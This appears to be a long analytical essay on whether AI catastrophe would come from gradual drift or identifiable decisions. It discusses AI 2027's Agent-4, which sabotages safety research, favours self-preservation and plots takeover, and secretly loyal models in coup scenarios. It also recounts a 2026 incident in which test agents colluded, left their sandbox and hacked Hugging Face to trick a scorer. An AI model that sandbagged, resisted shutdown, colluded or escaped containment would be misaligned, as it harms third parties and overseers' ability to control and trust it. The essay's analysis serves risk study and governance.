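Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because they compete with one another. Competition is a strong reason to automate an army but a much weaker one to automate police and courts, which mainly deal with a country's own citizens. For those institutions, Kulveit and colleagues cite lower costs and tighter control, since AI officials would not build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. These motives may well tempt a government, but they do not compel it. A prime minister who replaces police officers with machines because the officers might disobey is making a decision,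 since he could keep the officers and knows that this would preserve their ability to refuse orders.

In any one country, then, this chain resembles the version of the probability model in which every actor must go ahead, so one refusal can stop it. But the same savings and lobbyists would tempt all the actors, so their refusals would not be independent. They might also understand less and less of what they were approving. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still vote on laws while AI systems advise them what to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. The politicians formally have as many alternatives as before, but they can no longer judge them without help.

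Refusing also becomes harder with time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because almost everyone acting in the world, by then mostly machines, would not want them reversed. The last two steps are the hardest to excuse by pointing to a rival, and the last may also be the hardest to undo. The automation of police and armies matters most, because it happens while people who could refuse are still in their posts.

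### Resistance and sleepwalk bias

Jedlička objects that hardly anybody in these scenarios fights back. In his view, the only feedback that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe is the kind that makes things worse. He expects people to organize, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as farm workers did against threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička imagines one political bloc of people whose income depends on AI and another of people who have lost their work to it.

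He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States regulates much less, so he would expect several different outcomes. Fear of advanced AI might also redirect its development before it arrives, a possibility he calls the "social singularity".

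Jedlička overstates how passive the people in these scenarios are. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries, and describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. In Critch's third version, people ask officials to shut the automated companies down, but governments find they could do so only through civil war. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and expects some states to slow down and then fall behind. But all three cover resistance in only a sentence or two, and none explains why it would fail in every country. A claim of global and permanent disempowerment needs that explanation.

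Jedlička's precedents are not very reassuring either. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment might go on for a long time before any revolt interrupted it. Conflict makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but a violent struggle over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

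Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict disasters tend to forget how hard others will work to prevent them. His examples are Marx, who thought the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the Y2K computer bug. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Forecasters also confuse predicting what will happen with warning what will happen if nobody acts.

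A reader commented on the post that only a representative sample of past warnings could show whether such a bias exists, and that some disasters, such as climate change, have happened despite warnings. Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason to worry somewhat less, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

Another reader offered the First World War as an example of the opposite mistake. The crisis lasted more than a month, so people assumed the diplomats would work something out. This fits Afflerbach's view that the leaders of 1914 were overconfident. They expected someone to stop in time, and so felt safer taking the next risk. A government that counts on public resistance to keep AI in check could make the same mistake.

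### Why people might see the danger and still not stop it

Schubert later listed conditions under which people really are likely to sleepwalk into disaster. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent than other problems. The problem may also be harder to solve than people expected, or conflict and free-riding may prevent them from acting together. He classes the First World War as a case of conflict. Gradual disempowerment would not come too fast, but it meets most of the other conditions.

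Drift would be hard to observe because life might be improving. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth, less crime and better public services while people's influence declines. Christiano thinks informed people would disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong. In Critch's story nobody can win a lawsuit against the automated companies, because antitrust claims depend on harm to consumers and the companies are supplying consumers with cheap goods. There might never be an event like the Sarajevo assassination or the ultimatum to Serbia from which people could recognise that a crisis had begun.

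The harms might also damage society's ability to respond to them. Bales (2025) describes four ways this could happen in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against their governments and cause lasting unrest. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people could use private hospitals and gated communities to escape the damage, and so have less reason to repair it. And disinformation could make it impossible to agree on what the problem was.

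This is the best reply to Jedlička and Schubert, because it gives reasons why resistance might weaken just when people needed it. But Bales deliberately looks at cases in which things go badly wrong. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, and then sets that possibility aside. We can therefore learn from his four mechanisms how a response could fail, but not how often it would.

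Competition is a further obstacle, because even a government that fully understands the danger may fear that a rival will overtake it if it slows down. Two governments racing to automate could each believe that only the other still had a choice, a belief the Stanford group found among the leaders of 1914. More warnings would not be enough to stop them without an agreement that both could trust.

### Remedies for drift, and what would count against it

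Removing the person who took a step does little good if almost anyone else would have taken it, so the remedies in these accounts mostly aim to change background conditions. Critch would lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies and governments more cooperative ways of dealing with one another, but says researchers still need to work out what level is tolerable. Critch also thinks a self-sustaining process can be useful, and that regulators competing to find good rules might form one. Kasirzadeh wants computer simulations of how harms combine, to help her network of oversight bodies recognize when a threshold is near.

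Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, what share of major company decisions AI systems make, and what share of popular culture people still create. The growing complexity of laws would be a rough sign that citizens can no longer follow them. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of property, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and through AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent.

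They acknowledge that limits on AI would cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade the limits, and that a country adopting them alone might lose ground to less scrupulous countries. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Their chain also shows that paying people an income would not be enough, because it can leave them more dependent on the state. Human oversight looks most useful in the police, the army and the courts, where a refusal still has force in that chain.

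Drift accounts are hard to test because they are compatible with most of what we might observe. Rising prosperity fits, since it is supposed to hide the loss of influence. Rising wages fit too, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. Someone who holds a drift account can also treat a failed protest as confirmation and a successful one as a possible delay.

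*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a follow-up to Schubert's post, recommends conditional predictions, because a forecast of disaster can cause people to prevent it. Drift accounts imply at least three conditional predictions that could fail:

- Where AI can do most of an industry's work and no law protects human control, firms that keep people in charge of important decisions should lose ground. If they held their market share for years, competition would be weaker than these accounts assume.
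- Once firms or public agencies have handed a task to AI, they should rarely take it back, even after it has done harm. Frequent reversals would count against the claim that losses reinforce one another.
- Governments that come to live mainly on AI revenue should respond less to their voters. If they went on losing elections and leaving office as before, institutions would not depend on being needed as much as Kulveit and colleagues think.

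Researchers can start checking the first two predictions in the industries and agencies that adopt AI earliest. Checking the third will take much longer, because a government must first depend on AI revenue. If that prediction proved right, voters would find out only after their government had stopped needing them.

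## Which accounts rest on decisions, and whose decisions are they?

In other accounts, an AI catastrophe depends on a step that an identifiable person or group could have refused to take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the danger depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern AI. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The accounts differ over whose choices matter most. Some focus on governments or company leaders, others on a small group that wants to seize power, and others on an AI system.

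### Governments that race or attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) examines the choices facing the United States and China. Some writers believe that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could dominate the world. A government that believes this has a strong reason to race, but Rendall and colleagues answer that it might lose, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control. The last danger is new, since the winner of an earlier arms race could at least expect to control its own weapons.

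Racing makes loss of control more likely because an unsafe system is quicker and easier to build than a safe one. A race also leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research. Officials might knowingly accept the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. That would be a calculated risk, like the one Bethmann Hollweg probably took in July 1914.

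*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies might race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit a company whether it raced or waited, so the harm does not affect its choice. The same reasoning can apply to governments.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two rivals can each rush out an AI system or wait. Being first is worth 100, and if both rush, each has an even chance of being first. Whether one or both rush, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000, an expected loss of 200 each. The table shows the expected result for one rival.

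| | The rival rushes | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| It rushes | −150 | −100 |
| It waits | −200 | 0 |

At a 20 percent risk, rushing is the smaller loss if the rival is certain to rush, but waiting is better if the rival would wait. The case for rushing then depends entirely on the belief that the other side will go ahead anyway. At a 5 percent risk, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Leaders may therefore race because they underestimate the danger, or because they see it clearly and don't trust each other.

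*Strategic Preemption* concludes that racing is the only rational strategy in such conditions, but it assumes that a company faces the same chance of total loss whether or not it races. That assumption fails if one side's restraint would persuade the other to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, an agreement to share enough of the winnings would also remove the reason to race. Checking each other's research helps less, because it slows the early stages but makes the final one less stable.

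Much therefore depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although a secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme. They trace the claim that there is a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in it. If they are right, an American president could not truthfully say that China would have raced anyway. Sharing methods for making AI safe would also be an easy alternative to racing. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of those weapons.

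A government that has fallen behind must instead decide whether to attack its rival's AI programme before that programme succeeds. Its motive would be that the leading state cannot bind itself not to exploit its advantage later, the same commitment problem that can push a declining state into an early war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to turn this motive into a deterrent. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. Expecting this, no state would make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

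The threat works only if rivals can see the bid coming, are able to stop it, and are willing to try. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt each condition. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the bid. On willingness, they cite a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organization. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Political leaders are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

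These doubts make war seem less likely, but they also weaken the deterrent, because a threat does not deter if nobody would carry it out. The doubts might also disappear in a crisis. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

Before attacking, a government would need to know how close its rival was and whether coming first would bring lasting dominance. It could hardly be sure of either. It could instead negotiate or wait for better evidence. Claiming that another state would have attacked anyway would be a poor excuse, because few other states would be able to, just as only Austria-Hungary was going to attack Serbia in 1914.

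The leading government also has a choice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. This would be very hard if the adversaries were already convinced that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them. But if they were uncertain, some reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

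### Company leaders and the vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, puts the decision inside a company. By September 2027, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an unreleased system, Agent-4, which make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. An older system, Agent-3, monitors the copies and finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often.

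OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

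The story has two endings, depending on the committee's vote. In one, the members continue, and AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down, bring in outside researchers and switch to a design whose reasoning people can follow. They end up with a superintelligence that obeys a few senior company and government officials, who then have power over everyone else.

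The committee has an alternative, which the safety team has described in detail. The committee members do not know whether Agent-4 is plotting against them, but they know enough to be worried. The company's own experiments have shown that if a model were plotting, training would not stop it and the company would be unable to tell. The lack of proof is therefore weak reassurance, and carrying on is a calculated risk.

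The defence that DeepCent would do the same is weaker than the committee's optimists suggest. OpenBrain could pause for a few weeks and lose only part of its two-month lead. In August, its AI systems were also speeding up its research twenty-five times, compared with ten times at DeepCent. But this argument depends on the size of the lead, which the writers chose. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. A committee there would have less time to investigate, and its refusal would be less likely to keep a dangerous system out of use.

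### A small group that seizes power

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a catastrophe that somebody intends. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI could free plotters from relying on soldiers and civil servants who may refuse orders. An institution's leaders could replace its staff with AI workers loyal only to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

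These might combine in one plot. Suppose the head of an AI company has sole access to its best model and tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to the company head. The army tests the new model, finds nothing wrong and installs it in its drones and communications. Some years later, the drones stop taking the government's orders. The company head made this decision long before anyone saw a coup, and needed very few people to agree.

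The fewer people a coup needs, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. If it needs twenty officers, and each is independently 80 percent likely to obey, the chance that all of them do is about 1 percent. If it needs three, the chance is about 51 percent. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later essay on an online forum, argues that AI with strong hacking abilities reduces the number needed further, because a small group that causes disruption at the right moment may not need overwhelming force.

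A plotter can choose not to attempt a coup, and would not lose ground to a competitor by holding back. The plotter needs to know whether the AI systems will obey and whether anyone left can stop the coup. Most people in the same position would presumably not attempt one, so replaceability is low, but it can rise if leaders expect one another to try. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that officials who took the danger seriously might merely install their own allies in AI companies or speed up the race with China. Someone could then seize power while sincerely believing that they were preventing a worse person from doing so.

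### An AI system as the decider

Agent-4 fits the definition of a decider well. It can do its safety research honestly or hold back on the part that might expose it. It knows that its aims differ from the company's, and it chooses the course that protects its own. In the ending where the committee carries on, everyone dies as a result. Agent-4 need not be conscious to do any of this. Rendall and colleagues call it a mistake to think that only a conscious system could be dangerous, because developers train AI to pursue complex strategies whether or not it is conscious.

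It is less obvious who or what is deciding. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens routinely as they work, but the collective tries to preserve itself. Saying that the collective decided is rather like a historian writing that Berlin decided something, except that the historian could name the people involved, while an investigator could not find a single copy of Agent-4 that was responsible.

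Agent-4's decision also followed from a human decision about how to train it. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and got a system that likes succeeding and treats other rules as constraints. Upbringing shapes statesmen too, but nobody trained Moltke on a budget and a deadline, with the option of spending the money differently to get a different result. We can therefore treat Agent-4 as a decider when we ask what to guard against, and still hold OpenBrain responsible for making it.

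AI systems are also more replaceable than people. Dismissing a general might have changed German policy, but deleting one copy of Agent-4 leaves 299,999 others that would do the same thing. A new model trained the same way would probably do so too, whichever company trained it. However, a developer can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which historians of July 1914 cannot do. The results are only partly reliable because, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response.

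Whether an AI system has a peaceful alternative depends partly on people. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation where humans fear that an AI system will gain power over them, while the system expects them to shut it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. To avoid this, the AI system would need to know what its developers intend and have some reason to believe them.

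### What one meeting leaves out

By the time the committee votes in *AI 2027*, earlier steps, some of them close to drift, have narrowed its choice to going on or falling behind. DeepCent is close behind partly because China stole the weights of an earlier model. OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, which seemed natural because nothing else was as good at it. In August, Chinese diplomats had sounded out the Americans about an arms control treaty without success, and by October the committee's optimists dismiss a treaty as extreme and unlikely. The scenario mentions the failed approach in half a sentence, though it may have mattered more than the vote.

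The two endings are also weaker evidence about the vote than they seem. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first by following what they found most plausible. They wrote the second by starting from the same point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. That is a sensible way to look for a way out, but it does not test whether one vote would have made the difference, because they chose the later steps to produce that result.

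The main reply in *AI 2027* is that a scenario has to be concrete to be useful. *AI 2027* says the scenario was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. It adds that many other branches were explored, claims no attachment to this one, and invites readers to start a new branch wherever they think the story goes wrong. This is a fair defence of the method, though it leaves open how often other branches would also depend on a single meeting.

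The team has since moved the decision to an earlier date and involved more countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team recommends an agreement among all the major powers, which suggests that it does not think a company committee should be the last safeguard.

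Rendall and colleagues do explain why a government's options might narrow. They warn that China, which may not be racing now, could feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is. Officials who say this are helping to create the rival they will later use as their excuse. This partly answers Jervis's student, who asked who had put the players in the prisoner's dilemma.

The coup account also has a gap, since it depends on a government having already handed its police, army or computer networks to systems that a few people control. Cost-cutting and competition could bring that about without any plot. Davidson and colleagues seem to recognize this, because most of their remedies apply long before a coup. They want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest models, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from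 several independent suppliers.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

If a disaster depends on a few decisions, laws can try to make those decisions slower and better informed. Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines legislation of this kind. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, the legislation would require companies at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as examiners do in large banks.

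Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. A further rule would block models whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies may use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

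These proposals would cover the danger in *AI 2027*, where a law about releases would not apply to Agent-4 because OpenBrain never releases it. The testers would give the decision-makers information they lack, and the wait would give them time to use it. Since every American company would have to wait, none could argue that a domestic rival would have gone ahead.

A Chinese rival could still catch up with an American company that waits. In *AI 2027*, a 60-day wait would use up OpenBrain's entire lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so it seems they could wait once and stay ahead, but each new generation of models would require another wait. He therefore wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, as well as cooperation with China on safety. These two goals may conflict, because controls that give the leading country time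 to be careful can also give the other country a reason to attack. In *AI 2027*, chip controls widen the gap between the countries, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

At home, the main objection is that the rules would protect the companies that proposed them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that serves the regulated companies rather than the public. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses adapting many small models could not. The worry extends beyond the administration. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs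 no regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Sacks's point about small models has little force if the law applies only at or near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. The objection is stronger for a growing company that is about to catch up, which would have to start paying for tests and evaluators just as it became a threat to Anthropic or OpenAI. The government could meet part of this objection by paying for the tests. Who sets the thresholds would matter more, and a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

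*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has now slowed down somewhat without it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the period could grow. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is far less than Amodei wants the law to require. Someone who suspects capture can take the difference as a sign that he wants others held back, but we should also expect it if he means what he says, because a company loses more ground by waiting alone than by waiting with its rivals.

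Whoever holds the power to block training becomes a new decision-maker, and Davidson and colleagues list heads of state among the likely coup plotters. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot use this power arbitrarily or in secret. The details of that process matter as much as the power itself, because a president who could halt every advanced AI project except one would have exclusive access to advanced AI, which makes a coup easier.

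## Do the AI events of 2026 look like drift or decision?

The four tests apply to real events of 2026 as well as to the fictional committee that votes on Agent-4. OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and Google DeepMind reported how much of its work AI now does. A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship also led to a headline about a third world war.

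None of these events was a catastrophe. We can ask whether a step was necessary for the harm that followed, but we can't yet know whether it was an early part of something much worse. Historians of 1914 have the opposite difficulty, because they know the outcome and tend to interpret every telegram in light of it. The 2026 events are also an unrepresentative sample, since they became public because somebody caught a failure or a company chose to announce something. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often drift or decision leads to harm.

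### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. According to the broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave that environment. Between 11 and 13 July some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They reached its production systems, read some internal data and copied four private collections of code.

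OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that OpenAI did not know were impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them anyway, not to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

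The agents knew what they were doing and could have declined. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they wanted to help their peers. One agent did decline, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined it, so switching off any one of them would have changed almost nothing. The people who ran the tests are more likely to have taken a step that mattered.

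OpenAI describes many of its staff's choices in its technical report on the incident. Staff switched off safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers because they wanted to know the most the models could do. They had trained the lead model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and they let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Staff had also seen warning signs since May.

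| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Went on testing in June |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | Advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and tightened access |
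| 7 July | The new restrictions were in place | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that linked it to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The best support for calling the break-in drift is that most of this was ordinary practice. A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to test it without safeguards, and persistence helps make a model useful. The makers of the test had not meant to include impossible tasks. None of these steps would have caused the break-in alone, and OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Another company might well have done the same. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026) lists BBC reports that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models have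 each hacked into three organizations.

The strongest candidate for a decision is the restart on 7 July, when staff let the tests resume two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own services. They could have waited another week while somebody read the agents' messages. This is a minimal rewrite in Lebow's sense, because it only extends a stop that had already begun. The wait would have had few drawbacks, but like a delay in the Tsar's mobilization, it would have helped only if people had used the time well. Staff could also have watched the tests more closely. OpenAI later found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. A reviewer that only alerted staff need not have spoiled the measurement.

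It is much less clear what the people who restarted the tests knew. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June saw that agents were using a message board. But OpenAI says that when it restarted the tests, neither the board nor the significance of the messages was apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. If so, the people with authority to act lacked information that other staff had. Critch and Russell would class that as "worse than expected" rather than "willful indifference", and it falls short of a calculated risk. An email warning those leaders against the restart would be enough to change that judgement.

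Until 11 July, OpenAI could have undone the restart by giving up some test results. After that, Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion itself, which it did days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face could replace its passwords and rebuild its servers, but nobody can be sure of getting copied data back. One of the outside investigators argues in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

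So the evidence favours drift until 5 July, followed by a decision whose makers may not have understood what they were deciding. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know who approved the restart, what they had read, whether anyone asked them to wait, whether they were under pressure to meet a release date, and how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs. OpenAI reports that in one such run, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to use, and were sometimes rewarded for it. If staff noticed that at the time, the decision that mattered may have come months before July.

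Prosecutors are now asking some of these questions. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena about the company's oversight and safeguards. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. "Foreseeable" is close to the knowledge test, though a court can also ask what a company should have known. According to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with the state under which an internal committee reviews each model's safety and security, so California has another line of inquiry. It would be useful to know whether that committee had reviewed the model that led the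 attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. OpenAI benefits if the cause was a rare combination of events, while a state that sues needs somebody to have been at fault. Wording can also favour one reading. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which state officials sent three weeks before METR published its count, calls the attacker "OpenAI's agent", in the singular.

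### Anthropic's promise to pause

In Anthropic's case, the moment of choice is easy to identify. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it published a new safety policy without that promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It instead promised regular public reports on risk, and said it would still delay a model if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

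Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a fixed point at which the company has to stop, danger might build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Painter was worried about drift, but a decision caused the worry. In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February change. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement is therefore weak evidence about the promise itself, since someone who wants faster AI is unlikely to object to dropping a commitment to pause.

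Rivals' conduct did not force Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The promise would have been little burden until the company had a model it could not make safe, so Anthropic could have kept it at least until then. And a promise to pause alone matters only if others continue. Anthropic can answer that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and that few had. This explains why the promise had become harder to keep than it expected, but not why keeping it would have been impossible.

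Later events suggest that a short pause was feasible. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. In November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But the promise Anthropic had dropped set no limit on the length of a pause. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can wait six weeks and stay ahead, but it can't wait indefinitely. Anthropic could have limited how long a pause could last and kept the rest of the promise.

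The case for drift is stronger on replaceability. Since OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 and Anthropic made its change, these two leading developers tie their caution partly to what others do, so each company that relaxes its standards gives the next a reason to do the same. Standards could fall across the industry without anyone wanting that. Still, only Anthropic could withdraw its own promise, which mattered partly because few other companies had made one.

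Anthropic had warned of catastrophic risks from AI for years. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one employee's estimate, made in September, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 percent. If the company's leaders believed its warnings and thought that pausing unilaterally would make matters worse, they were taking a calculated risk.

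Anthropic could restore the promise at any time, but people would have reason to expect the company to drop it again under pressure. Moltke could not give the Kaiser an eastern deployment in 1914 because his own staff had stopped planning for one. Anthropic has likewise given up a prepared way of stopping, although its delay in November shows that it can still improvise a short pause.

Anthropic's internal forecasts from early 2026 would do much to explain why it dropped its promise to pause. If its staff expected to build a model within months that would trigger the pause, it looks as though Anthropic dropped the promise to avoid having to keep it. If they did not, it was more likely adjusting to an industry that had not followed its example. It would also help to know whether Anthropic asked its rivals to make matching promises before it withdrew its own. On the public evidence, dropping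 the promise was a decision, and the argument is about whether it was a good one.

### AI research at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, it is hard even to find a step to test. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

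These figures fit a drift account well. An engineer accepts a machine's suggestion because it works, and a manager sees a team finish sooner. By October about 12 percent of changes needed no human help, and the company could have reached that figure without anyone setting it as a goal. If the share rose by one percentage point a month, a rate invented for illustration, half of all changes would go through without human help after a little over three years, and no single month would look like a turning point. An engineer who refused the machine's suggestions would soon seem slow, and a laboratory would expect its rivals to continue even if it stopped.

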